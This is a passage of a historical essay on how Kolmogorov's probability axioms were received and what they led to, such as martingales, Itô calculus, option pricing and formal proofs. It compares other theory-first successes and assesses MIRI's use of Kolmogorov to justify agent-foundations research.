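Even enthusiasts ignored Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional probability, which was arguably his most original contribution. Neyman worked out a simpler treatment of conditions with probability zero, and the French preferred to take the multiplication rule as an axiom. Paul Halmos later recalled that, as a student of Doob's, he had found Kolmogorov's approach puzzling and unconvincing.

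Younger mathematicians were more willing to adopt the system. In a seminar that began in Paris in 1937, Ville, Wolfgang Doeblin, Robert Fortet and Michel Loève argued for the axioms, which Borel and Lévy resisted. The next year they turned to processes in continuous time, where the 1933 framework was weakest.

### The textbooks

Cramér was the first textbook author to adopt the axioms, in 1937, and he used them again in his *Mathematical Methods of Statistics* (1946). He did not use what was new in Kolmogorov's book. The 1937 text does not mention conditional probability, and the 1946 text treats it as it was treated before Kolmogorov.

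The English translation appeared in 1950, 14 years after the Russian one. Mathematicians probably did not accept Kolmogorov's formulation immediately, but the delay, which Nualart takes as a sign of this, is weak evidence. Specialists such as Doob had been working from the original since 1934, and persecution and war had disrupted mathematics across Europe. Feller, Wald and von Mises fled, and the Nazis murdered Antoni Łomnicki.

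Two other books of 1950 reached a wide audience. Halmos's *Measure Theory* gave teachers a convenient account of the mathematics behind the axioms. Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, the most admired introduction to the subject, avoided measure theory by keeping to outcomes that can be listed in a sequence, although Feller had been Kolmogorov's strongest supporter at Geneva.

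*Stochastic Processes from 1950 to the Present* (Meyer, 2009) reports that the disputes over foundations had ended by 1950, but that many probabilists, particularly in the United States, still thought teaching Lebesgue's integral wasted time and offended intuition. While Doob was writing *Stochastic Processes* (1953), many colleagues complained that measure theory was killing the charm of their subject without adding anything new. He first tried to write the book without the word "measure", but gave up because the text became unreadable. In the published preface, he describes probability as "simply a branch of measure theory".

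Meyer thinks Doob's book made probability respectable even to the Bourbaki group. Shafer and Vovk say Bourbaki was never persuaded and that its disdain held back French probability in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Insurance, statistics and genetics after 1933

Neither Shafer and Vovk's account of the reception nor Bingham's (2005) survey of later work, in *Doob*, mentions an insurer, statistician or physicist who corrected a calculation because of the axioms. Both works are mainly about theory, so the absence of such an example is not conclusive. But the careers of people who knew both the axioms and the applications also suggest that the axioms did not lead to such corrections.

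Sundberg dates Cramér's fundamental work on insurance risk, for example, to 1930–32, before the axioms. When Cramér later included the axioms in a textbook for statisticians, he did not need Kolmogorov's chapters that went beyond older methods. Egon Pearson told Doob in 1935 that probability was so closely linked to statistics that teaching it separately would be a mere tour de force.

Kolmogorov's own applied work did not depend on the axioms either. In 1940 he re-examined botanical data that a postgraduate, N. I. Ermolaeva, had collected to test Mendel's prediction that three quarters of the plants from certain crosses show the dominant trait. She had apparently reported discrepancies. Kendall and colleagues explain that Kolmogorov考虑ed how much the theory predicts this share should vary from group to group. In groups of 100 plants, its standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about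 4.3 percentage points. He scaled the observed deviations by the predicted standard deviations and found that they fitted the normal curve well, using a calculation that Abraham De Moivre could have followed in the eighteenth century.

Doob's interview contains the closest example of someone correcting a practitioner using the new definitions. In 1934 the statistician Harold Hotelling told a class that nobody knew whether uncorrelated random variables must be independent. (Two variables are uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages.) After class, Doob gave him a counterexample, the sine and cosine of an angle picked at random. Each averages zero and so does their product, so they are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1, so the sine must be 0 whenever the cosine is 1.

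Hotelling understood at once. Doob thought Hotelling had not previously absorbed the idea that any suitable function on a probability space is a random variable. The new definition made the example easy to find, but the classical theory contains an even simpler one. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². X and XY both average zero, so X and Y are uncorrelated, although X determines Y.

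### Martingales

The argument that the axioms did more than consolidate existing practice rests on random processes. Meyer describes the progress in this area as also being progress in calculation, because probabilists could now treat the probabilities for a whole process as one object.

Lévy had objected that Kolmogorov's model contains only one random draw, whereas chance enters a random process at every moment. Doob answered that there is a single draw, but an observer learns its result gradually. The events that the observer can tell have or have not occurred by time n form a sigma-field, Fₙ. If the draw is a record of three coin tosses, F₁ contains 4 events, F₂ contains 16 and F₃ contains all 256. Probabilists now call this growing family of sigma-fields a filtration.

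A martingale is a sequence M₁, M₂, … in which each Mₙ is known at time n and

E(Mₙ₊₁ | Fₙ) = Mₙ.

In words, the expected next value, given everything known so far, is the present value. A gambler's capital in a fair game is an example. The left-hand side is a conditional expected value in the general sense Kolmogorov defined in 1933.

A stopping time is a random time T for which the event "T ≤ n" belongs to Fₙ for every n. Meyer's example is the time of the first fire an insurance company has to deal with in a year. By the end of January, the company knows whether that fire has happened. The time of the last fire of the year is not a stopping time, because a company that has had a fire in November cannot know then whether there will be another in December.

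This distinction determines whether we can validly argue that a process starts afresh at a random time. Suppose we toss a fair coin ten times. If the first head comes before the tenth toss, the next toss is still fair. But any toss after the last head is certainly a tail. Meyer notes that probabilists had long used this kind of argument, sometimes falsely because the time was not a stopping time.

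Doob proved that, under suitable conditions, the expected value of a martingale at a stopping time equals its starting value. For example, suppose a gambler with 3 coins makes fair one-coin bets against an opponent with 7 until one of them has all 10. The gambler ends with either 10 coins or none, and by Doob's theorem the expected final number is 3, so the probability of winning is 3/10. This answer is centuries old, but the method also works where counting cases is difficult.

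Bingham credits Hans Gerber with bringing it into insurance mathematics in the 1970s. Suppose an insurer gains one unit of capital in a year with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, independently each year. If its capital is *u*, the expected value of (2/3) raised to next year's capital is

0.6 × (2/3)^(*u* + 1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(*u* − 1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)^*u* = (2/3)^*u*,

so this quantity is a martingale. Stop it when the capital reaches zero or after n years, whichever comes first. It equals 1 at ruin and is never negative, so the probability of ruin within n years is at most (2/3)^*u*. For a starting capital of 10 units this is under 1.8 per cent, however large n is. Lundberg and Cramér had obtained bounds of this exponential kind before 1933, so here the new theory gave a shorter proof of an old result.

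Martingales shorten proofs, and medical statisticians also use them to work out how uncertain a survival estimate is. Patients join and leave a trial at different times, and many are still alive when it ends. The number of deaths so far, minus the risk of death summed moment by moment over the patients under observation, is a martingale. It remains one when patients drop out, provided that dropping out depends only on the past. Bingham calls martingale methods crucial in medical statistics and in the study of queues.

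Doob took the idea of a martingale from Ville's 1939 thesis, which he had reviewed, not from Kolmogorov's book. He later learned that Bernstein, Lévy and Kolmogorov had all studied such sequences. The ordinary ratio defines every conditional probability needed for coin tosses, but continuous observations require Kolmogorov's 1933 definition of conditional probability, because any exact record of past observations has probability zero.

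### Itô's calculus

Kiyosi Itô read Kolmogorov's book and Lévy's 1937 book while working at the Japanese government's statistics bureau. According to the abstract of his Kyoto Prize (1998) lecture, he had been dissatisfied with works on probability because they did not clearly define a random variable. He tried to restate Lévy's ideas, which relied on intuition, "using precise logic that Kolmogorov might use".

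He also wanted to follow the paths of the processes that Kolmogorov had studied in 1931 through their transition probabilities. The result, in papers of 1942 to 1951, was the stochastic differential equation

dX = μ(X) dt + σ(X) dW,

where W is a Brownian path. Over a short time dt, X drifts by μ(X) dt and also receives a random push of σ(X) times the change in W.

Ordinary calculus cannot handle the second term. If we divide a Brownian path from time 0 to time 1 into n equal steps, the change ΔW over each step is typically about 1/√n in size. The sizes of all n changes therefore add up to roughly √n, which grows without limit as n increases. The squares of the changes add up to about 1 for large n, because their sum has mean 1 and variance 2/n.

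To integrate W against its own changes, one adds up W × ΔW over the steps. W at the end of a step equals W at the start plus ΔW, so using end values instead of start values raises the total by the sum of the squared changes, which is about 1 however small the steps are. Itô always used the start value. An investor has to do the same, because they must choose how many shares to hold before the price moves.

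Over each step, W² changes by 2W × ΔW + (ΔW)². Adding up all the steps gives

W(1)² = 2 ∫ W dW + 1, so ∫ W dW = (W(1)² − 1)/2.

Ordinary calculus would give W(1)²/2. The extra term appears in general in Itô's formula of 1951. For a smooth function f,

df(X) = f′(X) dX + ½ f″(X) σ(X)² dt.

To show that such integrals exist, Itô used the fact that each change in W has average zero and is independent of the past. If H is the multiplier at each moment, the cross terms in the square of the integral then average to zero, so the average of (∫ H dW)² is the integral of the average of H². He could then define complicated integrals as limits of simple ones. Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *A short history of stochastic integration and mathematical finance*, explain that Doob noticed the argument does not need full independence and extended the integral to certain martingales in 1953.

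According to *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes*, Itô's work was largely unappreciated until Henry McKean's book appeared 25 years after the original paper. In *Memoirs of My Research on Stochastic Analysis*, Itô dates the revival to 1967, when Hiroshi Kunita, Shinzo Watanabe and Meyer extended the calculus to a much wider class of processes.

Doeblin had reached some of the same ideas earlier, using Ville's martingales. He deposited his notes with the French Academy of Sciences before going to the front, and killed himself in 1940 as the German army advanced. The Academy opened the notes in 2000.

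### Option pricing

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a year, and that money can be borrowed without interest. An option to buy at 100 will then be worth 20 or 0. Someone who borrows 60 and buys two thirds of a share will have 80 − 60 = 20 or 60 − 60 = 0 after repaying the loan, the same as the option pays. This costs 66.67 − 60 = 6.67 today, so the option should also cost 6.67, whatever the chance that the share rises.

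An artificial probability gives the same price. If the share rises with probability 1/3, its expected value is 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 90 = 100, which is today's price, so the price is a martingale. The option's expected value is then 1/3 × 20 = 6.67.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes solved the continuous version in 1973, and Robert Merton introduced Itô's calculus into the field in the same year. Let the share price S follow dS = μS dt + σS dW, and let V(S, t) be the option's value. By Itô's formula,

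dV = (∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S²) dt + (∂V/∂S) dS.

Someone who owns the option and sells ∂V/∂S borrowed shares cancels the dS term, which carries all the randomness. What is left must earn the interest rate r, so

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0.

The drift μ has dropped out of the equation, as the chance of a rise did in the example. If the interest rate is zero and the volatility σ is 20 per cent, the equation gives a price of 7.97 for a one-year option to buy at today's price of 100.

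Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska recast the theory in terms of martingales in 1981. Corcuera (2021) writes in *The Golden Age of the Mathematical Finance* that the general integration theory of Meyer's school in Strasbourg provided the mathematical basis for this work. *Mathematics and Finance* agrees that financial economists needed martingales and stochastic integrals, but adds that they did not need the mathematics in Bachelier's 1900 thesis, because later writers had put all of it in better form.

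This is a real change in practice, since traders now calculate prices that nobody could have justified in 1933, but it is less clear that the axioms made it possible. The one-year example needs only arithmetic. The Black–Scholes equation needs Itô's formula, for which measure theory and Wiener's 1923 work on random paths were in principle enough. Itô's original integral uses the independence of the paths' successive changes, which can be stated without a general definition of conditional probability. Harrison and Pliska's theory does need the general definition, because it values an option at any moment by its conditional expected value, given everything known by then.

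The historical evidence supports Kolmogorov's importance more than the logical argument does. Wiener's paths had been available for nearly twenty years when Itô and Doeblin found ways to do calculus with them, and both men knew the 1933 book. But Feller used to say that even without Kolmogorov's 1931 paper, people would eventually have worked out the theory of diffusion from Fisher's book on genetics. Bingham also gives Wiener much of the credit for persuading mathematicians and applied workers that measure theory was worth learning. The axioms probably made this research faster and easier to share, though Doob first had to repair them for continuous time.

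Finance also fits badly with Kolmogorov's account of what probabilities mean. He assumed conditions that could be repeated without limit, but a share has only one price history. Shafer and Vovk point out that this difficulty arises whenever the outcome of an experiment is a whole path.

### Quantum probability

Physicists already had a theory that did not fit the axioms, because some pairs of quantities in quantum mechanics cannot be measured together. In 1926 Max Born gave a rule for calculating the probabilities of measurement results in the theory, and John von Neumann put it into a general mathematical form in 1932.

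Suppose two distant detectors each receive one of a pair of particles. The first measures either A or A′ and the second either B or B′, and every result is +1 or −1. If all four quantities were random variables on one outcome space, then for every outcome

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

would be 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is always zero. Its average could not exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and an experiment in Delft in 2015 found 2.42.

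The axioms still hold for each pair of settings, such as A with B′, because the results of that pair have an ordinary joint distribution. Kolmogorov always took probabilities to be relative to a set of experimental conditions. But no single model can combine the four experiments if the result at one detector does not depend on the setting of the other. Physicists kept using von Neumann's formalism, in which two events need not have a joint event "both A and B", although Axiom I requires one.

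### Random functions in computer programs

A probabilistic programming language lets a user write a statistical model as a program that makes random draws, and then computes which values of those draws are likely given the data. Many of these languages treat functions as values, so a program can draw a function at random, such as a line y = *a*x + *b* with random *a* and *b*.

The axioms cover every program of this kind only if the set of functions has a sigma-field for which applying a random function to a random number always gives a random number. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no such sigma-field exists for the set of all measurable functions from the real line to itself.

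In 2017 Chris Heunen, Ohad Kammar, Sam Staton and Hongseok Yang proposed quasi-Borel spaces as a remedy. Kolmogorov started with events and defined random variables from them, whereas a quasi-Borel space starts with the random variables. It specifies which maps from the real line into a set count as random elements of that set. A rule that assigns a function fᵣ to each real number r counts as a random function if fᵣ(x) is a measurable function of the pair (r, x), so applying a random function to a random number works by definition. On the real line, quasi-Borel spaces give the same probabilities as Kolmogorov's approach.

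Language designers need this remedy because they have to give a meaning to every program a user might write. The random line can be handled without it, since two ordinary random numbers describe the line completely.

### Computer-checked probability

The axioms have also become the basis for proofs that a computer checks. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof language Lean, defines probabilities and random variables as Kolmogorov did. Kexing Ying and Rémy Degenne added Doob's convergence theorems for martingales to it in 2022. In 2025 Degenne and others constructed Brownian motion in Lean, using Kolmogorov's extension theorem and then his criterion for continuous paths.

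This library treats probability as a special case of measure, so these proofs could reuse results about length, area and integration that other contributors had already checked. This is a practical benefit of Kolmogorov's choice of foundation, although for now it mainly helps people who prove theorems.

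## Whether other theory-first successes were consolidations too

The 1933 axioms are one of several precedents that people cite for working out a theory early. MIRI's essay also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation and Claude Shannon's work on chess. Quantum computing is a stronger example, because its theorists designed algorithms and error-correction methods before anyone could build a useful machine. We can judge how closely each case resembles Kolmogorov's by asking the four questions about agreed results, available mathematics, old results and changes in practice.

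### Turing, Church and the human computers

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), many thousands of these people worked by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments. They followed effective methods, such as long multiplication. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can carry out with pencil and paper, without insight, to get the answer in a finite number of steps. People could check a multiplication without a general theory of such methods.

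Logicians did need one, because of a problem that David Hilbert had made famous. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method to decide whether any given formula of a standard system of logic is provable, and called this the main problem of mathematical logic. They expected such a method to exist, and logicians already had methods for simpler systems. Logicians could show that a particular method worked without defining methods in general, but to prove that no method existed they first had to define exactly what counts as one.

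Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, answered this by analysing what a human computer does. The person writes symbols on paper divided into squares. There are only finitely many different symbols, since otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. For the same reason, the person has only finitely many relevant "states of mind". They can see only a few squares at once, and each step changes one symbol or shifts their attention a short distance. Turing's machine does the same on a paper tape. To print 0, 1, 0, 1, … on alternate squares, for example, it needs four states:

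1. Print 0 and move right.
2. Move right.
3. Print 1 and move right.
4. Move right and return to the first state.

Turing conceded that any argument for such a definition must rest on intuition in the end, but he could check the definition against numbers that people already knew how to calculate. He showed that his machines can produce the digits of π, of *e*, of every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and of the real zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves. If the definition had excluded π, it would have been wrong, just as Kolmogorov's axioms would have been if they had given the wrong odds for two dice.

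Church had published a different definition a few months earlier, based on repeated substitution in formulas. Kurt Gödel found it thoroughly unsatisfactory and seems to have accepted it only after seeing Turing's analysis, although Turing proved the two definitions equivalent. The logician Emil Post complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which could blind people to "the need of its continual verification". All three could judge the proposals because they already had a good idea of what a person can do by rote.

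Turing's main results went far beyond what people who computed by hand knew. He showed how to write any machine's instructions as a string of symbols, and designed a universal machine that reads such a string from its tape and imitates the machine the string describes. He also proved that no machine can determine, for every set of instructions, whether a machine following them will eventually stop producing digits.

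Suppose some machine could tell from any machine's instructions whether it ever gets stuck. Then another machine, M, could go through all the sets of instructions in order and list the machines that never get stuck. For each n, M prints 1 if the nth machine on the list has 0 as its nth digit, and 0 if it has 1. M never gets stuck, so M is itself on the list, say in place k. M's kth digit must then differ from itself, which is impossible.

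For each machine, Turing also constructed a logical formula whose provability depends on what the machine prints. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines get stuck, so no such method exists. Church reached the same conclusion independently. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic prediction from the 1938 edition of their book.

### Did Turing's theory lead to the computer?

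A team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, between 1943 and 1945. The universal machine came earlier, but historians disagree about how much it helped the engineers.

John von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, inspired the designers of the first modern computers. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, describe lecture notes, also from 1945, in which von Neumann clearly explained Turing's universal machine. He added that the analogy with a real computer breaks down because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Haigh and Priestley conclude that he valued Turing's work as a theory of what is computable but did not use it as a source for his design. They reject Jack Copeland's view that von Neumann credited Turing with the fundamental conception.

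The other early computer projects are better evidence than von Neumann's private thoughts. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania started building computers without knowing of Turing's paper. Turing's theory had its clearest effect in the late 1950s and 1960s, when academics made it a foundation of the new discipline of computer science. This supports MIRI's claim that the theory later proved useful, but doesn't show that engineers needed it to build computers.

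### Shannon's chess program

MIRI's essay describes Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) as an explanation of how to program a computer to play perfect chess. The paper does explain this, but only briefly. The program would list every possible move, every reply and so on to the end of each game, then work backwards from the results. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

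Most of the paper is about how to play tolerably well, using methods Shannon took from chess players. His program scores a position by adding up the usual values of the pieces, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It looks a few moves ahead and assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. He pointed out that chess players also calculate this way, following a line of play until the position is quiet and then judging it.

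Mathematicians had also studied chess. Ernst Zermelo published a theorem about it in 1913, and people often credit him with reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that he did not use this method. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. The first proof by backward reasoning seems to be in von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, which Shannon cited.

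Some machines and programs came even earlier. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Turing designed a chess program in 1947 and tested it by working through it on paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. Electronic computers were already in operation when Shannon wrote, and he mentioned a plan to try a simple strategy on one "now being constructed".

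Shannon combined these elements into a design that programmers could improve for decades, a considerable achievement. But his chess work is the weakest of the cases for early theory, because chess already had fixed rules, centuries of recorded games and strong players who could expose a bad program by beating it.

### Calculus, geometry and Hilbert's idea of ripeness

The nineteenth-century foundations of calculus are a much clearer example of consolidation. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and people relied on it long before anyone could justify it properly. In 1758, for example, Alexis Clairaut used it to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, about a month later than it actually did, on 13 March.

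The weak point was the treatment of very small quantities. To find how fast x² grows, one increases x by a small amount h and calculates

((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h.

One then drops the h to get 2x. But dropping h seems to require that h is zero, even though the division required h to be nonzero. Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass removed this difficulty by defining limits. The ratio has the limit 2x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the ratio is within ε of 2x whenever h is nonzero and smaller than δ in size. Here the ratio differs from 2x by h, so choosing δ = ε satisfies the definition without setting h to zero.

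The answer is still 2x, and astronomers did not have to recalculate any orbits, but mathematicians had to correct some proofs. In 1821 Cauchy himself claimed that a convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is always continuous, but in 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … has a sum that jumps. Later mathematicians found the extra condition that Cauchy's theorem needs. Like Kolmogorov's axioms, the new foundation mattered most to people who proved theorems about infinite processes.

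Hilbert's 1899 axioms for geometry had even older results to preserve. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles, each centred on one end of a line segment and passing through the other. The third corner is a point where the circles cross, but Euclid's postulates do not guarantee that such a point exists. If the segment runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the circles should cross at (1/2, √3/2), but a plane containing only points with rational coordinates lacks this point. Hilbert replaced such unstated assumptions with explicit axioms and kept Euclid's theorems.

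In a lecture in Zurich in 1917, published in 1918, Hilbert said that any object of scientific knowledge yields to the axiomatic method "as soon as it is ripe for theorizing about it", as translated by Tennant (1999) in *more on Hilbert's "Axiomatishes Denken"*. This suggests that axioms should come after a period of preparation. But unless one can recognise ripeness in advance, the statement is true of every success and doesn't help anyone choose a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hilbert also called decidability an important new field for research in this lecture. He was right that it was ready for a theory, though he did not expect the answer that theory gave.

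### Quantum computing before quantum computers

Quantum computing is the best evidence that a theory can succeed before the practice it describes exists. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985. In 1994, before anyone had built even a small one, Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could split large numbers into prime factors far faster than any known method for ordinary computers.

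Much of Shor's method is older number theory. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …, which repeat every four steps. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 divides

7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50.

The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle of remainders is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Shor's new step was to find the cycle's length with a quantum version of the Fourier transform, a standard tool for detecting repeating patterns.

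Many physicists doubted that a large quantum computer could ever work, because small disturbances spoil quantum states. Ordinary computers can protect data by copying it, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally changes it. Shor in 1995 and Andrew Steane in 1996 found ways to correct errors despite these limits by adapting ideas from ordinary error-correcting codes.

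A simple version spreads one qubit over three, so that a combination of 0 and 1 becomes the same combination of 000 and 111. The machine then checks only whether neighbouring qubits agree. If the first two disagree and the last two agree, the first has flipped and the machine can flip it back. These checks do not reveal whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so the combination survives. Shor's code used nine qubits because quantum states are also subject to a second kind of error that does not occur in ordinary bits.

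Theorists soon proved that arbitrarily long calculations are possible if the error rate of each operation stays below a threshold. In 2024 researchers at Google reported that the error rate roughly halved each time they enlarged the code on their chip, as the theory predicts below the threshold.

Shor's algorithm changed practice in cryptography before any machine could run it on numbers as large as those used in encryption. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

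There were therefore no existing quantum programs to organize, and the theory correctly described machines that did not yet exist. But researchers could work out how qubits behave from the established rules of quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested in experiments for decades. They took the theory of algorithms and error-correcting codes from computer science. Anyone who doubted a claim about a small quantum circuit could use the rules of quantum mechanics to calculate the circuit's result by hand.

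### The cases compared

| Theory | Agreed results beforehand? | Mathematics available? | Old results reproduced? | Practice changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov's axioms, 1933 | Yes, from gambling odds to limit theorems | Yes, abstract measure theory | Yes, the classical rules | In research on random processes, and later in finance |
| Foundations of calculus, 1821–1872 | Yes, including predictions in astronomy | Partly; the real numbers needed a new theory | Yes, the slope of x² is still 2x | In proofs, but hardly in calculations |
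| Hilbert's geometry, 1899 | Yes, Euclid's theorems | Yes, algebra with coordinates | Yes, Euclid's theorems | In how mathematicians use axioms, but not in surveying |
| Turing and Church, 1936 | For hand calculation, but not for unsolvable problems | Yes, formal logic and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument | Yes, π and *e* are computable | Mainly from the late 1950s |
| Shannon on chess, 1950 | Yes, the judgement of strong players | Yes, game theory | Yes, the usual values of the pieces | Yes, in chess programs |
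| Quantum computing, from 1985 | For quantum physics, but not for quantum programs | Yes, linear algebra, number theory and coding theory | Yes, a quantum computer can run ordinary calculations | Yes, in encryption standards |

### How far "practice" can stretch

The table does not support the claim that successful theories always consolidate an existing practice. Turing's proof that the decision problem is unsolvable did not put any method on a firmer basis, and it contradicted what leading logicians expected. Shor's algorithm was for a kind of machine that nobody had used.

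Turing drew on the practice of human computers and Shor on that of experimental physicists, but neither group was doing what the new theory described. A defender of the claim could still count their work as prior practice, but that would change what the claim means. If experience in a neighbouring subject counts as practice, it is hard to say what doesn't. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that people need some experience of life to think of computing machines at all, but can then work out much of the theory without further experiments. If some experience of life counts as practice, every theory has a practice behind it, because nobody can theorise about something they have no idea of.

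On the loose definition, the claim no longer separates successes from failures. Around 1300 the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull designed devices made of stacked discs that he hoped could answer questions about God, the soul and the nature of goodness. Leibniz later hoped to settle disputes in metaphysics and ethics by calculation, but made little progress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both had centuries of debate to draw on, so by that definition they had a practice to consolidate, just as Turing did. But anyone could check a long multiplication, while people who disagreed about the soul had no agreed way to show that an answer was wrong.

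A narrower claim is true of all six cases: the theorists took their starting assumptions from subjects in which people could already tell right answers from wrong ones. Turing started from routine calculation, and Shor from quantum mechanics and number theory. They could then reach conclusions that nobody had tested, because other people could check the assumptions and each step of the proof. This also gives Hilbert's word "ripe" a meaning that does not depend on later success: a subject is ripe when there are reliable ways to reject a wrong assumption about it.

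The narrower claim also covers Einstein's thought experiments about relativity, which a commenter on Altair's essay cited and which seem to favour pure thought. Einstein reached new conclusions about time in 1905 without making new measurements himself, but he started from James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which physicists had tested and engineers were using. His theory also gives almost the same results as Newton's mechanics at everyday speeds, so it preserved the old calculations. Another commenter objected that such lists of successes leave out failed theories, without which we cannot tell how often a theory with well-tested assumptions turns out to be useful.

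## The argument from Kolmogorov to agent foundations

Soares cited Kolmogorov to defend MIRI's way of choosing research problems. In an essay for MIRI, he recommended looking for problems that we could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if we had unlimited computing power. From these, MIRI selected problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

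His main example is a program that makes as much diamond as possible. A related task, maximizing a score calculated by an indestructible box, has a known solution if computing power is unlimited. Marcus Hutter's theoretical design AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards those that conflict with its observations, then chooses the actions that the rest predict will earn the highest score. No such box exists for counting diamonds, so a diamond-making program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

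Soares expected solutions to such problems to be useful whatever form AI systems eventually took. He offered history as evidence that people can find them early. His historical argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. For centuries, probability lacked foundations, and people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes.
2. Kolmogorov and others made a concerted effort to formalise it, and they succeeded.
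3. Their theory led to tools for designing systems that reason reliably under uncertainty.
4. Questions about ideal reasoners are about as general as the question Kolmogorov answered.
5. Researchers can therefore work on these questions before anyone builds a generally intelligent machine.

### The "theory of misfortune"

Before Kolmogorov's axioms, probability lacked a satisfactory foundation. The classical definition was circular and could not handle most questions about endless series. But Poincaré and Borel had resolved Bertrand's paradoxes of the jewellery boxes and the great circle long before the axioms.

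Soares adds that people called the old theory a "theory of misfortune". The name was a joke among the students of Nikolai Luzin, a mathematician at Moscow University. It is probably a pun, since the Russian *teoriya veroyatnostey* (theory of probability) nearly rhymes with *teoriya nepriyatnostey* (theory of troubles). The same students called partial differential equations "partial irreverential equations" and finite differences "fine night differences". Physicists had relied on partial differential equations since the eighteenth century, so a nickname from this group is poor evidence that a subject was in trouble.

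Neretin's *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders* dates Luzin's greatest intellectual influence to 1915–1924 and lists both Kolmogorov and Khinchin among his students, so the joke probably dates from around 1920. It may have reflected real discomfort with the foundations of probability, but Khinchin and Kolmogorov still published their theorem on random series in 1925.

### Was there a concerted effort?

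The effort to find axioms was deliberate but uncoordinated. Hilbert asked for them in 1900, and about a dozen mathematicians proposed systems before Kolmogorov's book appeared, but many of them did not know of one another's work. Kolmogorov seems not to have read Bohlmann's Rome paper, few people outside Russia could read Bernstein, and hardly anyone noticed Daniell.

Shafer and Vovk describe Kolmogorov as synthesising earlier scholars' ideas. Some of those scholars had been working on other subjects, such as Borel, who was studying infinite series. Researchers who wanted to repeat this success would have reason to collect accepted results and support neighbouring mathematics, as well as work on the formal problem directly.

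### Which tools needed the axioms?

Soares concedes that researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without a formal understanding of probability. But he thinks they would have found it harder to design highly reliable algorithms, and he lists some of the tools they would have lacked.

One of these is a check for hypotheses to which a system gives a prior probability of zero, since it can never learn that they are true. Suppose each observation is 1,000 times more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Odds of a million to one against the hypothesis become even after two independent observations, but a probability of zero stays at zero however many observations follow. This matters to anyone designing a learning system, but it follows from the multiplication rule, which De Moivre had in the eighteenth century.

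Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, record which quantities depend directly on which others. Specifying every joint probability for 20 yes-or-no questions takes 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, or more than a million. If each answer depends directly on at most three earlier ones, eight conditional probabilities per question are enough, or 160 in all. The mathematics comes from the classical rules of probability for finitely many events.

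Soares also mentions proofs that an algorithm eventually finds the best way to act. Many of these concern infinite sequences of trials and use countable additivity, so they do rest on what the axioms consolidated. But his list as a whole is better evidence for the value of probability theory than for that of the 1933 axioms.

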